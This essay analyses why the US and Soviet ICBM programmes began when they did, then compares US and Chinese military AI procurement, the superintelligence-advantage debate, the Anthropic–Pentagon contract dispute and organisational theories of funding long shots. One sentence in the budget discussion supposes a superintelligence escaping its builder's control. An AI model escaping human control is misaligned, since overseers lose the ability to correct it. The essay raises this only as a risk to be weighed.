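RAND, a research group the air force had just set up, calculated in 1946 that a rocket needs a speed of 4.4 miles (about 7.1 kilometres) per second to travel 6,000 miles. If the rocket burns alcohol, its exhaust leaves at very roughly 2.2 kilometres per second, so it must weigh about 25 times as much full as empty. Fuel and oxygen then make up 96% of the starting weight, leaving 4% for the engine, tanks and warhead. With kerosene, the exhaust leaves at about 2.8 kilometres per second, and that share rises to about 8%. The staff's objection was sound, even though these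 figures leave out the speed a real rocket loses to gravity and air and the speed it gains by dropping parts on the way up.

The air force also knew what it would cost to push ahead regardless. In March 1947 Lieutenant General Ira Eaker told Congress that a missile with a range of 5,000 miles could be ready in five years at $250 million a year, an effort on the scale of the atomic bomb project. Each year would have cost more than ten times the $22 million that the air force got for all its missile research in the next budget. Eaker recommended spending the money as a precaution, but he doubted that missiles would replace bombers as the main weapon within 15 years.

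### Evidence of bias, and evidence against it

In June 1947 Brigadier General Thomas Power ranked the air force's missile projects and put long-range missiles fourth out of five, behind weapons to help bombers get through, shorter-range missiles, and missiles to shoot down attackers. He reasoned, correctly, that for at least ten years only bombers would be able to deliver a bomb at long range.

Some of the strongest doubts came from outside the air force. Vannevar Bush, a civilian engineer with no career in bombers to protect, had organised American military science during the war and went on overseeing weapons research until 1948. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket would be "impossible for many years". In a book published in 1949 he added that atomic bombs were too scarce and expensive to put on a missile that would probably miss.

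Pilots' prejudice may have contributed to the choice of winged missiles, but it probably does not fully explain it. A Convair official who went to Washington to save MX-774 came away with the impression that some air force leaders thought vehicles without cockpits had no place in the service, though Snark and Navaho had no cockpits either. Many people outside the air force also preferred wings. The German rocket team had planned a winged missile to cross the Atlantic, the US Navy was building one called Regulus, and Soviet engineers later designed one much like Navaho.

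There were good reasons to prefer a winged missile to a ballistic one. A winged missile could correct its course until it reached the target, and it met less heat because it flew more slowly. It was also much smaller and cheaper. In January 1951 RAND compared two rockets designed to carry an 8,000-pound warhead 4,000 miles. The winged one weighed 180,000 pounds, while the ballistic one weighed 1.3 million pounds and would cost three times as much.

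Technical caution doesn't explain everything, though. Late in 1948, supporters of MX-774 within the air force asked for 15 more of the rockets for research, at a cost of $1.5 million. The air force's development command preferred to spend the money elsewhere, and the last appeal had failed by the spring of 1949. The $1.5 million was a small price for learning about heat and guidance, the same problems that officers gave as reasons to wait.

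The air force was also far more patient with a worse idea, the nuclear-powered bomber. It spent years on the project, even though the reactor would expose the crew to radiation and a crash could scatter radioactive material. By the time the Kennedy administration ended the programme in 1961, it had cost more than $9 billion in 2011 dollars. Gainor rightly treats this as a fad of the period, but it still suggests that the air force applied a stricter test to a rocket than to an aircraft.

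### Von Neumann and the lighter bomb

RAND at first preferred ramjets for long-range missiles, but by October 1949 it had concluded that rockets were better for ranges beyond about 3,000 miles. With the Korean War, the air force's research funds more than doubled, from $238 million in the 1950 budget to $523 million the year after. In January 1951 the air force gave Convair a new contract for a ballistic missile, soon named Atlas, but at first allocated only $500,000 for a six-month study. For two years air force headquarters rejected its own research officers' requests to speed up Atlas, partly because it did not expect a usable missile for another decade.

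On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded the first thermonuclear bomb, which used an atomic bomb to set off a much larger release of energy from hydrogen. It released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT (10.4 megatons). At 82 tons, the device was too heavy to put on a missile. But in March 1953 the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller told the air force's scientific advisers that, by 1960, a bomb weighing less than a ton could yield one megaton. That was 50 times the yield planners had assumed for the Atlas missile.

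Bernard Schriever, a colonel who was there to discuss a bomber, saw what this meant for missiles. In May he visited von Neumann at Princeton to make sure he had understood. Twelve days later Trevor Gardner, the air force secretary's new assistant for research, made the same trip. In October Gardner set up a committee of 11 scientists and engineers under von Neumann, code-named Tea Pot. Gardner later said he had picked members who could win over doubters in the air force and elsewhere in the government.

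The committee reported on 10 February 1954, two days after Bruno Augenstein of RAND published a study with similar conclusions. Both the committee and Augenstein expected a warhead of about 1,500 pounds. The table shows how the missile changed, using figures from Air & Space Forces Magazine and Gainor.

| | 1951 plan | After the 1954 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | 8,000 pounds | about 1,500 pounds |
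| Accuracy (half of all shots must land this close) | 1,500 feet | 2 to 3 nautical miles |
| Length | about 160 feet | about 75 feet |
| Engines | 5 to 7 | 3 |
| Launch weight | about 1 million pounds | about 250,000 pounds |

The lighter warhead shrank the rocket, and the bigger explosion made aiming easier. The energy of a blast spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance. Producing the same blast pressure twice as far away therefore takes eight times the energy. Turned round, the radius of destruction R grows with the cube root of the yield Y:

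R ∝ Y^(1/3)

A 1-megaton bomb has 50 times the yield of an early 20-kiloton atomic bomb and about 3.7 times the radius of destruction. If the early bomb wrecked everything within half a mile, the 1-megaton bomb would do so within about 1.8 miles.

But this rule accounts for less than half of the change in the accuracy requirement. Multiplying 1,500 feet by 3.7 gives about 5,500 feet, or a little under one nautical mile. The committee set the requirement at two or three nautical miles, which relaxed it by a factor of 8 to 12. Blast alone would have justified that change only if the bomb had a yield of at least 10 megatons.

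The rest of the change came from accepting a lower chance of success with each shot. If misses scatter evenly around the target, the chance of landing within the radius of destruction R is

1 − 0.5^((R/A)²)

where A is the distance within which half the shots land. Under the old requirement, with the old bomb and its half-mile radius, the chance was about 88%. With the new bomb and an accuracy of two nautical miles it was about 36%. With the old bomb at that accuracy, it would have been 3%. These percentages depend on how much damage counts as success, and a large city is a more forgiving target than an airfield.

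Augenstein had nearly the same warhead in mind and relaxed the requirement only to 3,000 feet. Two expert groups writing in the same week differed by a factor of at least four, so the number was partly a matter of judgement. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie suspected that the original 1,500 feet came from what bombers could achieve, though he admitted he had no evidence for it. If he was right, bomber doctrine had slowed the missile through the standards officers wrote into its specification, without anybody arguing against missiles.

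### Atlas gets priority

On 19 March 1954 the air force secretary, Harold Talbott, ordered Atlas to go ahead under Gardner's plan, which called for $1.5 billion over five years. The service's top commanders had agreed to the plan partly because they feared the army would take over ICBMs if they refused. In June the air force's vice chief of staff ordered development "at the highest speed possible", according to the National Park Service's *The American ICBM Program*. Schriever, by then a 43-year-old brigadier general, set up his headquarters in a disused church school near Los Angeles, where his officers wore civilian clothes to avoid attracting attention.

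Schriever gave technical direction of the project to a new engineering firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, instead of letting Convair run it. In return, Ramo-Wooldridge could not bid to build air force missiles itself. Schriever and Gardner also paid for a second version of each important part in case the first failed. The body of Atlas was so thin that it kept its shape only under gas pressure, and some engineers feared that it would crumple when the engines fired. According to the National Park Service, the air force therefore ordered a second missile, Titan, in October 1955.

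The heat problem had also eased. In 1952 H. Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory, worked out that a warhead should have a blunt nose rather than a sharp one. A blunt nose pushes a shock wave ahead of it, so most of the heat goes into the air instead of the warhead. Hugh Dryden, who ran the government's aeronautics research, later said that this discovery and the light bomb had turned the ballistic missile from a practical impossibility into a near certainty.

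Atlas failed on its first flight in June 1957 and succeeded on its third, on 17 December. The first missiles went on duty in September 1959. By 1962 the air force put the cost of the programme, including twelve squadrons of missiles, at $5.2 billion. Snark stayed in service only until 1961, and Navaho never entered service. The money spent on Navaho was still partly useful, because the engines that powered Atlas grew out of Navaho's rocket booster.

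### The Soviet Union builds a much bigger rocket

American bombers could reach Soviet cities from bases in allied countries. The Soviet Union had no bases near the United States, and its bombers were poor. Stalin had ordered an exact copy of an American B-29, but when it entered service in 1949 it could reach only the western United States, and only on a one-way flight. A new jet bomber also lacked the range for a round trip. The Tu-95, a long-range propeller bomber, did not enter service until 1956.

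The Soviet Union had also assigned ballistic missiles to its artillery. The army had used rocket artillery with great success in the war and wanted long-range rockets more than the air force did. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, worked under the armaments ministry rather than the aircraft industry. When his bureau came up with a winged missile in the early 1950s, he passed it to aircraft designers and concentrated on ballistic ones.

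This arrangement did not produce an early start on an ICBM, although Beard's reasoning implies that it should have. Gainor, drawing on Asif Siddiqi's history of Soviet rocketry, reports that Stalin cared much more about atomic bombs and the aircraft to carry them than about missiles. Between 1947 and 1949 the government spent nearly seven times as much on nuclear weapons as on missiles. Stalin met Korolev only once, and his high-level missile committee closed in 1949. Korolev spent these years copying the V-2 and extending its range. His most ambitious design, the R-3, was meant to fly 3,000 kilometres, which was far too short a range to reach America.

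Stalin died in March 1953, and in August the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb. That autumn the leadership asked the physicist Andrei Sakharov how much a later model would weigh. His estimate of five or six tonnes was based on a design that never worked. Korolev had been planning an ICBM for a three-tonne warhead and had to make the missile much larger. On 20 May 1954, two months after Talbott's order, the government formally approved the missile, which became the R-7.

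The R-7 weighed about 280 tonnes, roughly two and a half times as much as Atlas. It flew successfully on 21 August 1957 after two or three failures, depending on the account. The dummy warhead broke up on the way down because Soviet engineers had been slower to learn about blunt shapes. On 4 October an R-7 put Sputnik into orbit, a job well suited to its enormous lifting power.

The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), was a poor weapon. It took so long to prepare and needed such a huge launch pad that the Soviet Union built only six pads. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet Union had about 20 warheads on ICBMs of all types, and the United States had 179.

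The United States and the Soviet Union had both learned from the V-2, but they had different facts by the time they designed their ICBMs. American designers knew that a light thermonuclear bomb was coming and how to shape the warhead, and both facts were secret. Much of the difference between Atlas and the R-7 comes from a wrong estimate of the bomb's weight rather than from different ideas about war.

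### How armed forces come to adopt new weapons

Political scientists have several theories of how armed forces change, and these make different predictions about this case. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that services rarely reform themselves, and that civilians step in when a foreign threat grows, often with the help of officers at odds with their own service. Gardner and Schriever seem to fit this pattern closely.

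Fear of the Soviet Union clearly helped to sell Atlas, but the idea came from news about the bomb. Gardner went to see von Neumann in May 1953, before the Soviet bomb test that August, which the National Park Service presents as the event that led RAND and von Neumann's committee to look at ICBMs again. Von Neumann wanted the committee to warn in strong terms of a Soviet lead, but the other members made him tone it down because the intelligence on Soviet missiles was so thin.

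Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gave less weight to civilians and rebels. He argued that respected senior officers change a service from within by creating a career path for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. Schriever's headquarters gave missile officers a command of their own, but the air force created it after deciding to build Atlas. It therefore helps explain why the missile succeeded, but not why the decision came in 1954.

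In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista argued that new American weapons usually begin with scientists and middle-ranking officers, who then gather support from above, while in the Soviet Union the push usually comes from leaders reacting to developments abroad. Atlas fits the American pattern well. The R-7 is a mixed case, because Korolev proposed it himself but the leadership based its size on what Sakharov told them about the bomb.

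### Whether doctrine delayed the American missile

Beard called the argument about thermonuclear bombs a "false issue". He pointed out that atomic bombs were already getting lighter by 1948, and that the thermonuclear bomb was almost certain to succeed once President Truman ordered work on it in January 1950. On this view, the air force could have planned for a light warhead years before it did. The Eisenhower administration, which took office in January 1953 and brought in Gardner, finally changed the air force's mind.

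Gainor answers that Truman's order did not guarantee a thermonuclear bomb, because nobody had a workable design until Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951. He adds that Beard ignored the new bombs' much greater power, which allowed missiles to be less accurate.

The two explanations predict different dates for committing to an ICBM. If attachment to bombers was the main obstacle, the Soviet Union, where the artillery ran the missile programme, should have committed well before the United States. If the obstacle was the lack of a suitable bomb, both should have committed soon after learning what a thermonuclear weapon could do. They committed two months apart, which favours Gainor's explanation.

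The bomb's effect is hard to isolate because both countries also changed leaders early in 1953, and a new government might have approved the missile even without a new bomb. But in December 1952, before Eisenhower took office, an American advisory committee had already suggested relaxing the accuracy requirement, apparently because of the first thermonuclear test. Schriever also gave the bomb as the reason when he testified to the Senate in 1956, more than a year before Sputnik gave the air force a reason to make excuses for its delay.

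Schriever believed that the Soviets had started well ahead, as Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him saying. In one sense they had, since Korolev's bureau worked on ballistic missiles without a break from 1946, while the American air force had no ballistic missile under contract for most of 1949 and 1950. Yet Atlas made its first successful flight only four months after the R-7 did. If neglect delayed the Americans, it was probably by months rather than years.

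The R-7 is also hard to reconcile with Gainor's argument, because its planned warhead was heavier than the 8,000-pound one that had made Atlas look so unattractive in 1951. If weight was the obstacle, the Soviets should have waited for a lighter bomb too. They went ahead because an ICBM would give them their first dependable way of striking American cities, while for the United States it would only add to what its bombers could already do. In the simple decision rule, the payoff V was higher for the Soviet Union, which justified a larger cost C. If the American air force had lacked foreign bases and good bombers, it might well have paid for the million-pound missile of 1951.

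The new bomb therefore explains when both countries committed, and the Soviet Union's weaker position explains why it accepted such an unwieldy rocket. Doctrine mattered less. It helps explain why the air force refused $1.5 million for test rockets while still paying for a nuclear-powered bomber, and it may have led the air force to set the accuracy requirement too high.

Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, is often the main example given for the doctrinal explanation. He opposed Atlas even after 1954 because he expected it to fail or at best be unreliable. But in 1958 he backed Minuteman, a smaller, solid-fuel missile that crews could keep ready in a silo and fire at once. Atlas crews had to pump in liquid oxygen at about −180 °C just before launch, which took around 15 minutes even in the later models.

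## Military doctrine and AI in the United States and China

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the American armed forces both expect AI to change how they fight. If doctrine drives technology bets, as Beard argued it did in the missile race, the two militaries should buy different kinds of AI, and to some extent they do. But neither is funding the largest bet in AI, training ever bigger models.

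### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders divide the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army into three parts. Mechanisation gave it modern machines, informatisation links those machines through networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI. President Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentization in his reports to the last two Communist Party congresses.

*China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the doctrine of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). PLA planners regard information as the decisive element of modern war. Under their theory of "system destruction warfare", a military paralyses its enemy by hitting what the enemy's forces depend on, such as command posts, sensors and communications. In a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", AI's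 role is to find those weak points.

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024 to learn what the PLA was trying to buy. Several were for decision support software, which helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. One was for a program to predict how political events would develop, and another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA's distrust of its own officers' judgement gives it an unusual reason to want decision support.

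For targeting, the PLA mostly wants help finding and tracking things. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones, so the PLA repeatedly asked for AI that can recognise vessels from underwater sound. It also asked for AI to track satellites. Its cyber requests included decoys to lure intruders and a tool for testing encryption methods. One of those methods was probably a standard that Japan's government gave up in 2013, so the PLA may hope to read messages it intercepted long ago.

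Probasco and colleagues left most requests for drones to a later study, but the PLA has publicly shown its interest in them. At its September 2025 parade, it prominently displayed drones and autonomous combat aircraft that fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

Most of the requests had small budgets, many set deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The contracts the PLA awarded in those two years look similar. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still led, but the small budgets and the wide spread of awards are consistent with a buyer that is funding many inexpensive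 projects and expects a lot of them to fail. The data leave out classified contracts, though, and a published request doesn't show that anyone delivered a working product.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The American plan is a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In the memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven projects, each with six months to show a first result.

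One project, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes. GenAI.mil offers leading American models to the department's three million staff. The rest cover simulation, office work, deterrence and turning intelligence into weapons faster. The memo gives no budget for any of them.

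It also says little about how AI would win a war. Its main argument is for speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. A new board can waive internal rules that slow things down, but it can't waive laws. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Congress's defence act for 2026 also contains binding requirements.

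Hegseth also told every service chief and combatant commander to appoint someone to develop ways of fighting alongside the new tools. Here officers have to work out the doctrine after the technology arrives, whereas in Beard's account of the missile race the doctrine came first.

### How much of this needs the largest models

The table compares the two programmes. Its last column is an estimate based on the nature of each task, because neither the PLA's requests nor the memo sorts the work by model size.

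| Task | PLA requests, 2023–24 | Pentagon memo, 2026 | Need for the largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Forecasts of political events, coordination of forces | Agents for planning and battle management | High for planning and reading text |
| Targeting | Combining satellite, video and sonar data | Agents that help carry out strikes | Low for recognising objects |
| Drone swarms | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once | Swarm Forge | Low, since a drone carries little computing power and can lose its radio link |
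| Cyber operations | Decoys, tracing intruders, encryption tests | No public project, though the memo has a classified annex | High for finding flaws in software |
| Office work | Translation, reports on foreign news | GenAI.mil, Enterprise Agents | Moderate |

The American and Chinese militaries want AI for many of the same jobs, and the clearest differences come from each side's position. The PLA wants to find submarines because American submarines could sink its ships in a war over Taiwan. The United States has the leading AI companies, so it can give their models to all its personnel and see what they do with them. Doctrine seems to affect which jobs each force gives to AI first more than whether it adopts AI at all, since both have decided to.

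The public plans do not require either force to train a giant model of its own. Some of the PLA's requests were for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. The 30-day rule is likewise based on the Pentagon using models the public can already buy.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the country that first builds the most advanced models need not be the one that gains a lasting military advantage. Probasco and colleagues similarly argue that the PLA could match or beat the US military at putting AI to use, even though it trails in frontier models.

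### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

Those arguments assume that AI will remain a very useful tool. Another school of thought holds that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would gain a decisive strategic advantage and could overpower every rival.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that superintelligence could give its builder an "unmatched strategic advantage", and that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. It also cites a congressional advisory commission's call for a "Manhattan Project" to build such AI. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that the advantage could come from decisive cyber weapons, advanced drone swarms or weapons nobody has thought of, and that superintelligence could presumably upend nuclear deterrence. A country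 about to lose the race might therefore consider striking first.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that superintelligence would let China destroy America's nuclear capabilities. In an interview for Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, he said that people who work on nuclear security "have a very hard time getting behind that idea". He attributed the idea to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who, by Sheehan's account, believes that China could also use superintelligence to destroy America's cyber capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. Sheehan does accept that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each races because it fears that the other will.

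Some arithmetic shows why a specialist might balk. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten only

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

of the time. Even at 99% per submarine, there is about a 10% chance that one survives, and one can destroy many cities. An attacker would need near-perfect success against submarines, mobile launchers and bombers on the same day.

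Believers can reply that the chances might not be independent. A superintelligence might find a single flaw, perhaps in the command network, that disables everything at once. That is possible, but the attacker would have to risk its own cities on a method it could not fully test without starting the war. A lead might also be short. China's best models are only months behind America's, according to *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, so the leader would have to build and use its new weapons before the other side caught up. The believers' best answer is that superintelligence could speed up weapons development so much that a lead of a few months would be worth as much as a lead of decades is now, but nobody has evidence that settles whether it would.

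### What the disagreement does to the size of the bet

The decision rule, p × V − C > 0, tells an actor whether to commit. To find out how much to commit, the chance of success p has to depend on the amount spent C. A simple assumption is

p = C / (C + K)

where K is the amount that buys an even chance. More money always helps, but each extra unit helps less. The expected gain, V × C / (C + K) − C, is greatest when

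C = √(V × K) − K

Let K be 100. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 144 as an ordinary but very useful technology, and another 10,000 if it also brought a decisive advantage. The best bet then depends on how likely the actor thinks a decisive advantage is.

| Chance that the advantage is decisive | Payoff V | Best amount to spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 144 | 20 |
| 1% | 244 | 56 |
| 10% | 1,144 | 238 |
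| 100% | 10,144 | 907 |

In this invented example, people who agree on how hard superintelligence is to build can justify budgets that differ by a factor of 45 solely because they disagree about the payoff. Someone who puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 10% should still spend twelve times as much as someone who rules it out. To defend a small budget, Sheehan's specialists would have to think the chance very low, or the prize much smaller than 10,000.

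Believers can abuse this reasoning, because any project looks worthwhile if they imagine a big enough prize. The sum also leaves out harms, since C doesn't include the risk that superintelligence escapes its builder's control or that racing for it provokes a war.

Judging by the Pentagon's public plan, American officials don't seem to fully believe that AI will provide a decisive advantage. If they did, they would want a secret national project rather than models that are sold to everybody. But the plan is weak evidence of their views, because private companies are already making the bet and the government gets much of the benefit without paying for it.

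### The armed forces as customers

The US Air Force paid for Atlas and wrote its specification, but the companies that train frontier models fund them with their own revenue and investors' money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. Allowing for inflation, that is about ten times what the Atlas programme had cost by 1962. Hegseth's memo treats this private investment as a national advantage that the department should exploit.

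Military doctrine opposed to language models can't hold them back as easily as it could a weapon built only for the military. Even if every general in the Pentagon thought the models useless, companies would still build them for other customers. But generals who want to use them get a product designed for office workers and programmers, subject to its makers' terms of use.

Hegseth's memo anticipated a dispute over those terms. It required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every new contract for AI services.

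Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label under American law for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. The Next Web covered the case in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

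Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

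Whatever its motives, the Pentagon was ready to give up one of the best models rather than let a supplier limit how it fights. Competition among suppliers made the loss smaller, since in January the department was already planning to put Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). If officials had thought that a slightly better model could decide a war, they would have had more reason to compromise.

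The appeals court's reasoning could apply to companies other than Anthropic, since any company that runs and updates its own model can influence that model. The PLA is less exposed to this kind of influence from DeepSeek because it can download a model and run it on its own computers, where the company has no practical way to enforce limits on the model's use.

### What the two leaders agreed in November 2026

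On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on a limit for military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", using the administration's term for super intelligence.

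Bessent described the agreement in two ways that don't quite match. In one version, people should take part in any military decision that AI makes, which would cover a drone's choice of target. In the other, no major operation should begin unless a human is involved, which would still allow a drone to choose a target on its own.

The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying the two countries should work together on AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

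In September the United States and China agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But a binding agreement looks unlikely, since Trump spoke against global rules for AI on the day he met Xi (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

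Neither side would have to give up much under Bessent's narrower wording. Decision support software is designed to leave the final choice to a commander, and most of the PLA's targeting requests were for finding and tracking. Under that wording, an officer could approve an operation in the morning and let software pick the targets for the rest of the day. The Pentagon's Agent Network project might test the limit first, because its agents are supposed to help all the way to the strike.

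## Who controls the budget and who can stop a project

Two organisations can agree on a technology's chances and the value of success but still make different bets, because different people have to approve the spending. When the American air force cancelled the MX-774 missile in 1947, some of its officers wanted to keep it. They could have continued the work if they had controlled their own budget, but without one they could only appeal the decision.

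### How many people have to agree

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) treats organisations as ways of combining fallible judgements. Anyone who reviews projects will sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project alone, so a project that one person rejects can still be approved by another. Government departments are usually close to hierarchies, and a market with many investors is close to a polyarchy.

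Suppose each reviewer passes a good project 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and they judge independently. If two reviewers must both agree, they pass

0.7² = 49% of good projects and 0.3² = 9% of bad ones.

If either can approve alone, they pass

1 − 0.3² = 91% of good projects and 1 − 0.7² = 51% of bad ones.

The strict rule rejects half the good projects, while the loose rule funds half the bad ones. The payoff from a good project determines which mistake costs more. The table assumes 100 proposals, 10 of them good, and a loss of 10 on each bad project that is funded.

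| Who must approve | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Total gain if a good project earns 40 | Total gain if a good project earns 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7 | 27 | 10 | 1,130 |
| Both of two | 4.9 | 8.1 | 115 | 899 |
| Either of two | 9.1 | 45.9 | −95 | 1,361 |
| Two of three | 7.8 | 19.4 | 119 | 1,374 |

When a good project earns a modest amount, the strict rule makes money and the loose rule loses money. The loose rule earns much more than the strict one when a good project earns a large amount. The two rules earn the same when a good project earns 90, which is also the point where funding every proposal without reading it would break even.

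The last row shows a committee that decides by majority vote, which Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added to the comparison in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. It does slightly better than the others in both columns, but three people have to read every proposal. One drawback of committees that Sah and Stiglitz mention is the time they take up.

A long shot has a small chance of a very large payoff, so it suits the loose rule, under which one funder's approval is enough. The advantage is bigger in practice because a good long shot often looks just like a bad project. Suppose only one expert in ten would back a sound but strange idea. If two experts must agree, they will approve it 1% of the time. If its inventor can go to ten independent funders, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

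A foolish idea that appeals to one expert in ten will find money as easily as a good idea with the same support. Bostrom and colleagues warned of this danger. The mistake is tolerable if only the funder who approved the project bears the loss, but it may not be if a failed project can hurt other people. Investors also need to judge independently, because ten who all follow the same fashion are not much better than one.

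### Why funders go on paying for bad projects

Somebody has to be able to stop a project once it has started. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the soft budget constraint around 1980 to explain why socialist economies had so many inefficient firms. Managers knew the state would cover their losses, so they cared little about profit.

Most explanations of why governments keep funding bad projects were political, such as fear of unemployment. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), Dewatripont and Maskin showed that a funder who cares only about profit can do the same. In their model, a manager asks a bank to fund a project. A good project takes one stage to finish, and a bad one takes two. The manager knows which kind it is, but the bank finds out only after the first stage. For example, each stage might cost 10, and a bad project might bring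 in 15 once it is finished.

1. At the start, the bad project is a loss of 5, because it costs 20 and brings in 15. A bank that knew this would refuse.
2. After the first stage the bank has already spent 10. If it stops, it loses all 10. If it spends another 10, it gets 15 back and loses only 5 overall, so it pays.
3. The manager sees this coming. A finished project brings a manager reputation and perks even when the bank loses money, so the manager applies.

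The bank would do better if it could convince managers in advance that it would stop the project, but they know it won't want to when the time comes. The problem is worse for a government that counts the manager's benefits as well as its own money, because it has even more reason to finish the project.

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to split the money among several lenders. If the first bank has only 10, a second bank must pay for the second stage. The first bank can raise a bad project's value by supervising it closely, but it must share the gain with the second bank, so it supervises less. If the finished project would then bring in only 9, nobody will pay another 10 to complete it. This makes the threat to stop believable, so managers with bad projects don't seek funding.

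This works only on managers who would lose something if the bank stopped. A researcher who gains skills and a reputation from an unfinished project will apply anyway.

Splitting the money also discourages some of the best projects. A capable manager with a very profitable two-stage project may choose a quicker, less profitable one if he or she doubts that the second loan will come. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a market can settle into either small lenders and short projects or large lenders and long ones, and the second pattern can be better for everyone. They suggested that British and American finance resembled the first pattern and German and Japanese finance the second, though they admitted that the model was highly stylised.

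### Why a funder who cannot stop screens so heavily

In *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, Qian and Xu (1998) found that funders screen projects heavily in advance when they know they will be unable to cut them off later, and lose promising ones as a result.

An invented example shows why. Out of 100 proposals, 10 are good and earn 30 each. The managers of the other 90 learn that their projects are bad after a trial costing 1. If they expect the funder to stop bad projects, they quit after the trial, and the funder makes 10 × 30 − 90 × 1 = 210. If they expect a rescue, they hide the problem and continue. Each bad project then loses 5 in total, as in the bank's case, and the funder's return is 10 × 30 − 90 × 5 = −150.

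If the second funder first screens proposals with two reviewers who must both approve, it funds 49% of the good projects and 9% of the bad ones, and makes about 107. Screening keeps its budget viable but rejects about half of the good projects.

Reviewers know much less in a new field. If they pass 25% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones, the funder loses 15 and would do better to approve nothing. The funder that can stop projects still makes 210, because it learns from the trials and doesn't need to know much beforehand.

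### Soviet rockets and Soviet computers

By this reasoning, a planned economy should do best where people know a lot before they start and worst where they have to try many things to find out what works.

Soviet engineers had a working electronic computer by 1951, and their best machines of the 1960s were respectable. But nobody could have known in advance which designs, programs and uses would matter most. At the end of the decade, the Soviet leadership settled on a single family of compatible computers and had engineers copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. A planner who has to choose early and can't easily drop the choice has good reason to prefer a design that already works elsewhere. Copying also meant that the Soviet machines were already years behind when they arrived in the early 1970s.

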